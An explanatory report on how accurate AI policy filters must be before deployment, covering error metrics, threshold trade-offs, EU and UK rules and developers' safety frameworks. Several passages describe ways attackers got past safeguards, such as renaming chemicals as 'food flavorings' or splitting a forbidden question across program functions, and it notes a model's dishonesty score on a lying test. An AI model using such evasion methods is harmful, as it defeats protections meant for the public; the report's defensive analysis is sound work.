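# How reliable an AI policy-enforcement system must be before production use

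## What a policy filter does and the two ways it errs

A policy filter is the automated part of a product that checks content or actions against a written policy and allows or blocks each one. The policy might forbid instructions for making a nerve agent, sexual images of children, or the deletion of files that a user never mentioned. It might also forbid something milder, such as discussing cheats on a gaming forum. Companies that offer AI models to the public add filters because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not always work. The filter and this training are both safeguards, which are measures that protect a product from misuse or error.

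Every filter that has to judge meaning lets through some items that break the policy and blocks some that do not. Better engineering reduces both kinds of mistake but rarely removes them, because forbidden and permitted material often look alike. A request to find the weak points in a program may come from an attacker or from the program's owner. Isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash may look like work on a poison, but it led scientists to captopril, a drug for high blood pressure.

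### Where the filter sits

A filter on the user's input can stop a plainly forbidden request before the model generates anything, but it runs without access to the answer. The input can include more than the message the user types. According to the help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Anthropic also runs the checks for its Fable models on files, web search results, stored memory and material from connected services. A document can therefore trigger a block even when the user's own words are harmless.

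A filter on the model's output can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question, but attackers have found ways around this too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes people who got a model to replace the names of sensitive chemicals with phrases like "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless on its own. Others got past the input filter by splitting a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and telling the model to reassemble it.

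The researchers, all at Anthropic, responded with an exchange filter, which checks the request and the answer together as the answer is being written. They then paid people to attack both designs. The attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against separate input and output filters, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange filter, roughly half as many per attempt. With a count as small as two, the ratio could easily be off, but the direction is as expected. The exchange filter cost about 50% more to run.

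Filters can also check actions. An agent is a model that uses tools to do things such as run commands, edit files and send email. Many of these actions are hard to undo, so the filter has to check each one before it happens. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter for the company's programming agent that checks shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the user's project. The filter receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's own explanations, so a persuasive but wrong justification cannot sway the result. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the filter is now on by default for subscribers on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

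### Kinds of filter

The simplest filter is a set of fixed rules, such as "block any message containing this word" or "allow any command that only reads files". Fixed rules can enforce some policies exactly. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a mathematical study of filters for agents, gives the example of an assistant that can send email and move money. A program can enforce a daily cap on transfers by adding up the amounts, and it can block everything the assistant tries to send after the user has revoked access. A rule against emailing personal information to strangers is harder to enforce, because something has to judge whether a text contains personal information, and that judgement can be wrong. Word lists are bad at such judgements. A ban on "kill" blocks a programmer who wants to kill a frozen process but allows a threat that doesn't use the word.

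Hash matching can find only material that investigators have already catalogued. The system computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, from each uploaded file and looks it up in a database. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company sent 15,079 child-safety reports to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for such reports, in the first half of 2026. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier that looks for material absent from the databases produced another 2,018. These figures count only detected material, so they don't show how much either method missed.

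A trained classifier is a model that has learned to separate forbidden from permitted content using examples labelled by people or other models. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that developers never give a traditional classifier the policy itself, so it has to infer the policy from thousands of labelled cases. Such classifiers are fast and cheap to run, but they must be retrained when the policy changes.

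OpenAI's alternative is a language model that takes the written policy and the content together, reasons about how the policy applies, and returns a decision with its reasoning. Developers can then change the policy by editing text. This approach takes more time and computing power. In some launches before October 2025, OpenAI used as much as 16% of total compute on safety reasoning. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate.

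The last kind, a probe, is a very small classifier that works from a language model's activations rather than from text. Activations are long lists of numbers the model produces as it processes words, and the probe turns them into a score for harmfulness. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) contrasts the probe with a text monitor, a second language model that checks what goes in and comes out. The text monitor can be precise but adds cost and delay. The probe reuses computation the main model has already done, so it can score every token (a word or piece of a word) and raise a flag in the middle of an answer.

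Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate language model needs about 8 billion. However, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes on Google's Gemini models, when trained on short prompts, did poorly on long ones until the researchers redesigned them.

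### What follows a flag

When a filter flags an item, the product can refuse or reroute the request. With Anthropic's Fable models, most flagged requests go to a less capable model, with a visible notice, but requests that try to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no answer from any model. Users can turn rerouting off, and a flag then pauses the conversation until they edit the message or pick another model.

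A policy filter can also refer decisions to a person. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a blocked agent is first given the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and asks the user.

The most severe response is to sanction the account with a warning, a suspension or a ban. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About one in ten appeals succeeded, but this doesn't measure a filter's error rate, because most banned users did not appeal and some bans have nothing to do with content, such as those for using the service from an unsupported region.

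How reliable a filter must be depends on the consequences of its errors. A wrongly blocked command in Claude Code usually leads to one retry, but a wrongly banned customer may lose months of work, so a filter that bans people on its own has to be right far more often.

### Counting the errors

Take an invented chat service that handles 10 million exchanges a day. One exchange in 10,000 is a violation, meaning that a careful reviewer who applied the policy would say it breaks a given rule. The company requires its filter to miss at most 5% of violations and to block at most 0.1% of permitted exchanges. If the filter only just meets both limits, an average day looks like this:

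| | Filter blocks | Filter allows | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violations | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Permitted exchanges | 9,999 | 9,989,001 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 10,949 | 9,989,051 | 10,000,000 |

All the basic measures are ratios between cells of this table.

- Prevalence is the share of all traffic that consists of violations: 1,000 out of 10,000,000, or 0.01%.
- The miss rate is the share of violations that the filter lets through: 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. Statisticians call it the false-negative rate. The share caught, here 95%, is recall.
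- The false-block rate is the share of permitted items that the filter blocks: 9,999 out of 9,999,000, or 0.1%. Its other name is the false-positive rate.
- The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the filter blocks, rightly or wrongly: 10,949 out of 10,000,000, or about 0.11%.
- Precision is the share of blocked items that really are violations: 950 out of 10,949, or about 8.7%.

Although this filter meets a demanding specification, more than nine in ten of the exchanges it blocks are innocent. This happens because violations are so rare that the 0.1% of permitted exchanges it wrongly blocks outnumber the 95% of violations it catches. If one exchange in 100 were a violation, the same filter with the same error rates would catch 95,000 violations and wrongly block 9,900 exchanges, giving a precision of about 91%. Precision depends on how common violations are, so a figure measured on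 one stream of traffic does not carry over to another.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is nearly useless here. The filter in the table makes 10,049 errors a day, while a filter that blocked nothing would make 1,000 and be 99.99% accurate.

The flag rate is easy to misread, because developers often publish it as the "refusal rate". Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05% for their final system, measured over a month of real traffic in a shadow run, in which the filter's decisions were recorded but did not affect users. When violations are this rare, the flag rate is close to the false-block rate, so it is a fair guide to how much the filter inconveniences ordinary users. It does not measure misses, since a broken filter that never flags anything would have a flag rate of zero.

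### Moving the threshold

Most classifiers and probes produce a score s, and the operator picks a threshold t above which the filter blocks. The false-block rate is the probability that s > t for a permitted item, and the miss rate is the probability that s ≤ t for a violation. Raising t lowers the false-block rate and raises the miss rate, taking the filter from blocking everything at one extreme to blocking nothing at the other.

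If the chat service lowers its threshold so that only 20 violations a day get through instead of 50, it also blocks permitted exchanges whose scores fall between the old and new thresholds. False blocks might rise from 9,999 to 30,000. Whether stopping 30 more violations justifies about 20,000 more false blocks depends on what the rule forbids.

Anthropic openly made such a trade-off when it launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "safety margin" in the cybersecurity filters, which the company set to block many requests it knew were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. After researchers at Amazon found a way around the filters, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging.

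A language model that answers only "block" or "allow" has no score to adjust, but changing its instructions can have a similar effect. The Claude Code filter is a cascade, in which a quick check covers everything and passes suspicious items to a more careful one. Anthropic instructs the quick check to err on the side of blocking. Used alone, it would block 8.5% of harmless actions and miss 6.6% of a set of real dangerous ones. Adding the careful check cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, Anthropic reports. That 17% is about nine of only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could be a good deal higher or lower.

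Setting a filter's threshold only selects a point on the curve of miss rate against false-block rate. For a fixed stream of items and fixed information about each, every miss rate has a lowest possible false-block rate. Ray uses a classical result in statistics to show that no rule or combination of rules using the same information can go below it. A filter can improve on both errors only if it has not yet reached that limit or if it gets new information, such as the request behind an answer.

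From outside, it can be hard to tell a better filter from a more lenient one. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Two months later, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut rerouted biology requests by about 85%, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company says it verified that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use (useful for both good and harmful ends) research content. It gives no miss rate for either version, so readers cannot tell how much of the reduction came from greater accuracy and how much from greater leniency.

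### Three meanings of "reliable"

People who call a filter reliable may mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that it seldom errs on ordinary traffic, that it holds up against people trying to beat it, or that it is running and someone would notice if it stopped.

A filter's error rate on ordinary traffic is an average over whatever users happen to send, so it doesn't show how well the filter holds up against an attacker. Someone who finds one wording that gets past the filter can keep reusing it, and the filter will then miss close to 100% of that person's attempts, whatever its miss rate was in testing. Kramár and colleagues found that their probes were nearly as accurate as language-model filters that use much more compute, and Google put probes of this kind into production. But they also report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of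 attackers who adapt to the filter.

A filter can also err by blocking harmless requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early prototype that 183 people attacked for an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None found a universal bypass, defined as a single method that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused so many harmless questions, and used so much computing power, that Anthropic did not consider it practical to deploy.

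Both kinds of test assume that the filter is switched on. On 27 October 2026 the internet company Cloudflare posted a status notice, *Issues with AI Security for Apps* (2026), about intermittent failures in the part of its commercial filter that detects unsafe topics. That August, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) had reported a much longer lapse, in which a single setting disabled both the filters' blocking and the logging of flagged traffic for eleven months. Neither error rates measured in advance nor red-teaming (deliberate attempts to get past the safeguards) would have revealed either fault. Finding them takes observability, meaning records and measurements from the live system that show what the filter is doing and how often it errs.

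## What laws, official guidance and company rules require

Laws and official codes in the EU, the UK and the US mostly require companies to measure a filter's errors, keep them low, or show that their safeguards are adequate. They let each company decide what miss rate and false-block rate are acceptable. The chat service in the example could not have taken its limits of 5% and 0.1% from a statute.

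The duties also vary with what the filter does. In the EU, a filter that scans private messages for child abuse material has to meet many conditions, while one that stops a chatbot from discussing cheats on a gaming forum has to meet almost none.

### Published error rates in the EU

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires providers that moderate content to publish a report on their automated moderation at least once a year, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". The largest platforms and search engines must report twice a year and break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. Most small firms are exempt. These duties have applied in full since February 2024.

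The Act does not define "rate of error", which weakens the duty a good deal. The chat service could truthfully report that 99.9% of its filter's decisions are correct, even though more than nine in ten of the exchanges it blocks are innocent. Another company could report the share of its removals that users successfully appealed. Neither figure shows how many violations got through, and nobody could use them to compare the filters.

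A filter may remove a post on its own, but if the user complains, Article 20 bars the platform from deciding the complaint by software alone and requires qualified staff to supervise the decision.

The Act governs services that carry or store material for their users, so it clearly covers a filter on posts and uploads. It is less clear whether the Act applies to a chatbot's own answers, unless the chatbot is part of a platform or search engine.

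### Scanning private messages

EU privacy law protects the confidentiality of email and chat messages, so providers need an exemption to scan them. Regulation 2021/1232 gave them one for child sexual abuse material, but it expired on 3 April 2026. Eight days earlier, members of parliament had voted 311 to 228 against prolonging it, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026).

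The gap lasted several months. The Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) records that the procedure for adopting a replacement ended on 23 July. The new rules run until 3 April 2028, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*. Scanning remains voluntary, and the exemption does not cover audio or end-to-end encrypted messages.

The replacement, the European Parliament and Council's *temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), keeps the requirement that detection technology be "sufficiently reliable". This means the technology must "limit to the maximum extent possible the rate of errors", and providers must put right the consequences of any error without delay. The regulation gives no figure for an acceptable error rate.

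The sensible reading of the test is that a tool should make no more false reports than others that detect as much, since the regulation's preamble refers to the state of the art in the industry. A literal reading would be odd, because the preamble explains "errors" as false positives, and a provider can nearly always reduce those by raising the threshold, until the filter reports nothing.

Another condition, human review, probably does more to protect innocent users. If the technology flags grooming, or an image not previously identified as abuse, a person must confirm the suspicion before the provider reports it to the police or a child-protection organisation. Matches with known material do not need this check. At the error rates and prevalence in the chat-service example, reviewers would discard more than ten innocent messages for every real violation they confirmed.

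Two further conditions affect how providers can build and test such a filter. Technology that scans text may look for suspicious patterns but must not be able to "deduce the substance of the content". This is hard to reconcile with using a language model to interpret conversations. Providers must also delete data as soon as they no longer strictly need it, including when a scan finds nothing suspicious. Measuring the miss rate on live traffic requires checking a sample of the messages the filter let through, so a provider that has to delete those messages may need to estimate the rate from test sets instead.

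The reporting duty is more specific than the one in the Digital Services Act. The European Parliament and Council require each provider to publish the number and ratio of false positives for each technology, the error rate achieved, and the outcome of users' complaints. Providers will use a standard form from the European Commission, which should make the figures easier to compare. The first reports are due six months after the regulation takes effect, so none is due before early 2027.

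### The UK's marks out of 100

The UK has come closest to a numeric standard. Under the Online Safety Act, the regulator Ofcom can issue a Technology Notice, which orders a platform or search service to use a particular technology to detect terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content. The technology must first be accredited as meeting "minimum standards of accuracy", which ministers approve on Ofcom's advice. The UK government published the final standards on 4 September 2026 as *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content*.

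The May draft in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) sets out the scoring. The developer answers questions and supplies evidence. An assessor gives each answer five points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, one if it has notable limitations, and none if it is missing or misleading. The final score is the total as a percentage of the maximum available points.

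A technology must score at least 80 on its performance metrics and at least 40 on every other objective, such as the quality of its test data or its handling of attacks. It must also score at least 60 on each of four broader principles (technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability) and at least 60 overall. Maintainability counts for 10% of the overall score, and each of the other three principles counts for 30%.

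If the assessor asks five questions about performance metrics, four robust answers and one blank earn 20 out of 25 points, a passing score of 80. Three robust answers and two weak ones earn 17 points, a failing score of 68. If every answer has notable limitations, the score is 20.

The marks measure the quality of the evidence about a filter's errors, and the draft sets no maximum error rate. The developer must measure the false-positive rate and show that the technology can detect the content and suits its intended setting. An assessor could reject a filter with very poor results on those grounds. Still, a thoroughly documented filter that wrongly flags 1% of permitted items might pass while a badly documented one that wrongly flags 0.01% fails.

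Accreditation only makes a technology eligible for a Technology Notice. Ofcom must separately decide whether ordering a given service to use it is necessary and proportionate.

Far more companies have to deal with Ofcom's codes of practice, which describe how platforms and search services can meet their duties on illegal content. The UK government explains in a memorandum that the codes' measures are not mandatory in themselves. A company that follows all the relevant measures counts as having complied, while one that uses its own approach must show that the approach is equally effective.

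The codes cover errors only briefly. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* deals with perceptual hash matching, which finds images that closely resemble a known one even if someone has resized or cropped them. Somebody has to set a threshold for how similar two images must be to count as a match. The draft calls for "an appropriate balance between precision and recall" but gives no values for either.

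Ofcom is widening the range of material that companies should look for. In May 2026, it decided in *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) to recommend hash matching for intimate images shared without consent. Its 16 November statement, *Online Safety* (2026), extends hash matching to terrorism content and recommends technology that can detect uncatalogued child abuse images. The November measures still have to go through Parliament, and Ofcom plans to consult on a broader range of harms in spring 2027.

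Vague wording about balance would leave much more room for error with new images than with catalogued ones, because a classifier has to assess each new image without a catalogued match.

### General AI laws and guidelines

Laws and guidelines about AI in general apply to filters mostly indirectly. The main ones are the EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice for general-purpose models, the UK's code on AI cyber security, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute.

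| Text | Whom it binds | What bears on a filter | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Automatic logs; "appropriate" accuracy and robustness; accuracy figures in the instructions for use | Applies from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that sign it | Safeguards that withstand attacks; input and output filters are a listed example | Voluntary; published July 2025 |
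| UK AI cyber security code | Nobody | Security testing before release; logs of system and user actions | Voluntary; published January 2025 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody | False-positive and false-negative rates as measures of accuracy | Voluntary; published January 2023 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Large developers of frontier models | A published safety framework; a review of safeguards before deployment | In force since January 2026 |

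The AI Act's accuracy rules will not cover most policy filters even when they start to apply. They are limited to high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants and deciding who gets credit, and content moderation is not on the list. The rules will cover a filter inside a high-risk product, because the whole system must be accurate and robust enough for its purpose. The EU postponed these duties in July 2026.

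NIST names the right measures and stops there. Its framework expressly leaves the tolerable level of risk to the organisation that uses it.

California's law may have more practical effect than its wording on safeguards suggests, because a large developer can face a civil penalty for failing to follow its own published framework. If a company chose to state in its framework that its bioweapons filter would miss no more than 2% of violations, the state could in principle penalize it if the filter missed more. That risk gives companies a reason to leave such figures out.

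No equivalent federal rule sets error limits for AI filters. The Federal Trade Commission's 2026 inquiry into AI companies' safeguards relies on the agency's general power over unfair or deceptive practices. The agency could use that power against a company that exaggerates how well its filter works, even though no law sets a performance standard for the filter.

### What developers promise before release

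AI developers' own frameworks come closer to a release test, but only for extreme harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers events that kill or seriously injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, so it does not apply to a filter for harassment or ordinary fraud. It tracks three kinds of AI capability that could lead to such events: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and speeding up AI research.

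The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework takes effect when a model's capability reaches the level OpenAI calls High, for example if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI staff must then identify each way the planned product could lead to the harm and choose safeguards against it. For each safeguard, they also choose how to measure its efficacy and what threshold it must reach.

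This is the clearest requirement for a number in any of these documents, but OpenAI chooses the number. The framework doesn't suggest one, though it does list possible measurements. Red-teamers can attack each monitoring system to measure its precision and recall, or record how much effort each successful bypass takes. The company can also time its patches for known bypasses and check whether human reviewers respond to alerts as fast as promised.

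OpenAI previously tested safeguards by rerunning its capability tests on the protected model, an approach it now calls "flawed". One likely reason is that a model can refuse every question in a standard test and still answer the same questions when an attacker rewords them.

An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence. It can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. The company's leadership makes the final decision and may act without the group, though the board of directors can reverse that decision. A filter that missed its threshold would therefore count against release but would not automatically prevent it.

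OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. Because the required level of protection can depend on what competitors do, it is harder to write as a fixed error rate.

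OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy California's law and the EU code. It covers smaller disasters, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI will not deploy a model without further measures if the risk that remains after safeguards exceeds "acceptable" levels, which the company again decides for itself.

The framework usefully requires OpenAI to write down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could invalidate that reasoning. For a filter, such a condition might be a newly published bypass or an upgrade that makes the model behind it more capable.

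Other developers have set standards that leave about as much room for judgement as OpenAI's "acceptable". The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for red-teaming to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework required a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A governance body within the company had to find the safety case "adequate" before general release.

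### Should the law set a number?

One argument for numeric limits is that they make filters easier to compare. Two vendors can both call their filters highly accurate, but a buyer can't compare them unless both have run the same test and reported the same types of error rate. Numeric limits are also easier to enforce. A regulator can check whether a false-block rate exceeds 0.1%, but it has to argue about whether a balance is "appropriate", usually with a company that knows far more about the filter.

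Several organisations pressed Ofcom to move in this direction. In its reply to comments on the accreditation scheme, Ofcom records that the National Crime Agency wanted test sets with a stated ratio of illegal to harmless content, and thought that running every technology on the same data would help build trust. Commenting on hash-matching technology, Videntifier suggested that vendors report results on named industry databases or a standard test set.

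The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, argued for a robust standard and independent evaluation of developers' evidence. It pointed to the damage a false positive can do by linking someone to terrorism or child abuse material.

Ofcom's main argument against compulsory test sets in its audit was that developers could cheat. Even if everyone had to use the same data, Ofcom would have no straightforward way to tell whether a developer had run the test honestly or processed the data to improve the result. This is a good argument against letting developers grade themselves, but a weaker one against numeric limits, because an outside tester with secret data could prevent most of this cheating.

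Ofcom's December 2024 *Technology Notices consultation* raised the possibility of independent performance testing, and an Ofcom annex listed metrics for which it would calculate benchmark thresholds. By May 2026 Ofcom had chosen audits and rejected mandatory independent tests, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). Independent testing would also have raised legal questions. The National Crime Agency favoured shared test sets containing real abuse images, but asked who could legally supply, check and store them.

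The other main objection is that harms differ. Ofcom notes that recognising terrorism content can take careful judgement of context, and Google pointed out that countries and companies define the category differently. One respondent observed that a classifier built to detect sexual extortion may label a request for child abuse images, a closely related harm, as harmless. These differences rule out a single number for every filter, but a regulator could set separate limits for separate harms if it defined each harm tightly enough.

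The choice of metric matters as much as the limit. Ofcom expects these technologies to work mainly on harmless material, so a realistic test set would contain far more permitted items than violations. The chat service's filter has a precision of 8.7% on real traffic, but its precision would be 99.9% on a test set in which half the items were violations. A developer could therefore meet a legal minimum for precision by raising the share of violations in the test set. The miss rate and the false-block rate do not change with the mix in this way, although a developer can still improve both by filling the test with easy cases.

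Any limit would also have to cover both false positives and false negatives, since a company could meet a cap on one by moving the threshold and letting the other rise. A regulator unwilling to set the limits could still require companies to publish both error rates for each harm and describe the test set. The EU's new rules on scanning messages do part of this, but the errors they specify for publication are false positives.

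## Turning a policy into a measurable requirement

Since the law leaves the error limits open, a company has to set its own, and it usually starts from a usage policy that contains no measurable standard. Suppose the rule in the chat-service example reads "You may not use this service to write scam messages." The rule is written for users, so an engineer can't tell from it whether a filter that stops 90% of scam messages is good enough, or how many honest fundraising letters the filter may block.

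### From a prohibition to a test

*Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sets out five steps for developers who want to show that their safeguards work. The first is to rewrite the policy as a requirement on the product. For example, a ban on using a model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. The institute also advises developers to state which attackers they have in mind and any assumptions they are making.

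"Must prevent" is still not a usable pass mark. Taken literally, it means that a single missed scam message is a failure, so every filter that has to judge meaning would fail. Under a looser reading, any filter that usually works would pass. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute asks which measurements and thresholds suit a given level of risk. It notes that some developers may need stricter thresholds than others, and leaves developers to set the figures.

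The second step is to list the safeguards, which the institute sorts into three kinds. System safeguards, such as the filter and training the model to refuse, stop people who can use the product from getting harmful output. Access safeguards, such as identity checks and bans, keep dangerous people off the product. Maintenance safeguards keep the other safeguards working over time, for example by paying outsiders to report bypasses and retraining the filter when they do.

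The list affects what the filter has to achieve. If the chat service's model refuses 80% of the scam requests that slip past the filter, 50 misses a day lead to 10 scam messages. The company would have to measure that 80% on requests the filter missed, since a disguise that gets a request past the filter may well get it past the model too. The company also has to say whether its limit applies to the filter alone or to the whole product. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* reports both kinds of result for an image generator. It gives the share of forbidden images that each of two checks catches, one on the prompt and one on the finished picture, and the share that at least one of them catches.

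Next the developer gathers evidence, such as red-teaming results, tests on fixed sets of examples and automated attacks. The AI Security Institute wants outsiders either to collect this evidence or to review it. The fourth step is a plan for repeating the assessment, because people keep finding new bypasses after launch. Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan show that the safeguards meet the requirement and will keep meeting it. The institute suggests publishing this reasoning, with redactions if necessary, and letting third parties criticise it. It also offers a template that turns the five steps into questions for developers.

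### The parts of a requirement

For the scam rule, a complete requirement might look like this:

| Part | The chat service's choice |
|---|---|
| Harm | The service helps someone trick another person out of money or account details |
| People guarded against | Ordinary users with no special skill at evading filters; a separate requirement covers skilled attackers |
| Violation | A careful reviewer who applies the written policy says the exchange breaks the rule; three reviewers vote on doubtful cases |
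| Unit counted | One exchange: a request and its answer |
| Limit on misses | 5% of violations |
| Limit on false blocks | 0.1% of permitted exchanges |
| Confidence | 95% confidence that each true rate is within its limit |
| Languages and groups | Both limits hold separately in each of the ten most used languages |
| Waiver | The head of safety, in writing, for at most 30 days; never the team that built the filter |

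Every error rate depends on how a violation is defined. In its image tests, OpenAI counts an image as a violation when the consensus of ten judgements by an automated grader is that it breaks the policy. That makes the count repeatable, but a mistake the grader makes consistently becomes part of the definition.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's model assesses the safety of each conversation after it replies. At a 1% false positive rate, the method on Claude Fable 5 caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as possible misuse, and 94% of those marked as high priority. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends asking what a safety test measured and which claims that measurement supports. The 78% and 94% figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they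 don't account for harmful conversations that both systems missed.

Zhang and colleagues count conversations, whereas the chat service counts exchanges, and this choice can change the measured error rate a great deal. If false blocks fell at random, a rate of 0.1% per exchange would interrupt about 2% of 20-exchange conversations, and someone who made 1,000 exchanges a year would have a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block. Real errors cluster, so a novelist writing about con artists would get many wrongful blocks and most people would get none. Counting by session can make the miss rate look better. A scammer who sends ten requests in one session will probably trigger the filter at least once. If one block counts as catching the whole session, the company could report an excellent miss rate while the service was still writing scam messages.

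For a filter that blocks single answers, the natural unit to count is the exchange. A company that bans users should count accounts. If it worries about a group that spreads its work over fifty accounts, it should count campaigns, since each account may look harmless on its own.

A requirement can include a number and still be too incomplete to interpret. In December 2025, xAI (2025) said it would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries in an internal biology and chemistry test. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a blog post about a version of the framework with the same limit, points out that xAI did not say whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safeguards. A model that answered 1% of plainly worded queries and 90% of disguised ones could therefore pass or fail, depending on whether the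 test included jailbreaks.

The confidence level limits the chance that an inadequate filter passes the test by luck. A filter with a true miss rate of 6% has about a one-in-three chance of missing ten or fewer violations in a test of 200, for a measured rate of 5% or lower. If the company requires 95% confidence, a score that only just meets the limit is not enough, and the company needs a larger test or a better filter.

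Each language and group needs its own limit because the filter can fail completely for one of them with little effect on the average. If 1% of the chat service's traffic is in Swahili, and violations are as common in Swahili as in other languages, the filter could miss all ten Swahili violations a day and add only one percentage point to the overall miss rate. It could also block 5% of permitted Swahili exchanges and use only half of the company's daily allowance for false blocks.

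Researchers have found this kind of unevenness in real filters. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) examined three classifiers for sexual and other unsafe images and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in pictures of everyday activities. According to OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers*, certain sentence patterns, such as calling a group selfish or foolish, tended to be classified as "hateful". OpenAI generated training sentences that filled the same patterns with either a demographic group or a random object, such as "black blanket". This reduced the bias "to some degree" and also made an earlier version of the model better at detecting hateful content.

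In *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, Pakzad (2026) argues for testing filters in the language and setting where people will use them. With only ten Swahili violations a day, collecting enough examples for a test takes a long time, so a company can't set a separate limit for every group. It should at least set limits for its main languages and any group the filter is known to misjudge.

The waiver matters because someone will eventually want to launch a filter that has failed. xAI's second limit was a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that xAI dismissed concerns about one coding model's result because it did not expect people to use that model as a general assistant. The reason may be sound, but the limit had no exception for coding models. A company that allows exceptions should say beforehand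 who can grant them and how long they last.

### Deriving the limits

Each limit is the tolerable number of errors divided by the number of chances to make one. Suppose the chat service's fraud team can use complaints and account checks to follow up about 50 missed scam exchanges a day. With 1,000 violations a day, the miss limit is 50 ÷ 1,000, or 5%. For false blocks, suppose a million people each make ten exchanges a day, and the company is willing to interrupt one in a hundred users daily. That allows 10,000 wrongful blocks among 9,999,000 permitted exchanges, or about 0.1%.

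These percentages are right only for the volumes used to set them. If scammers push violations up to 10,000 a day, a 5% miss rate lets 500 through, more than the fraud team can handle. The company should record the volume it assumed and revisit the limit when the volume changes.

The same limits would be far too lax for weapons instructions. Suppose users seek serious help with making a nerve agent in 20 exchanges a day. At a 5% miss rate, one gets through every day on average. Keeping the total to one a year would require a miss rate of about 0.014%. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, a tester would have to run roughly 22,000 different violations without a miss. Even then, the result would not cover an attacker who invents a new way to disguise a request.

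For harms like this, it makes more sense to set a limit on how hard the safeguards are to beat. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through the institute's five steps in this way. The person they guard against is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Paid testers try to get a set of dangerous requests answered, and the developer records how long it takes them. It then feeds the times into a model of risk:

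expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The developer calculates the harm with and without the AI assistant available. The difference is the harm the assistant adds, and it must stay below a limit, T.

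Safeguards reduce the risk by slowing attackers down. Suppose a project takes 100 answers and an attacker can use five a day, so an unprotected model would supply them in 20 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 30 days, the attacker needs 50 days to reach the same chance of success, and some attackers will give up before then. The company could then require that skilled testers need at least 30 days of work to get those 100 answers, and the system would fail the test if they got them sooner.

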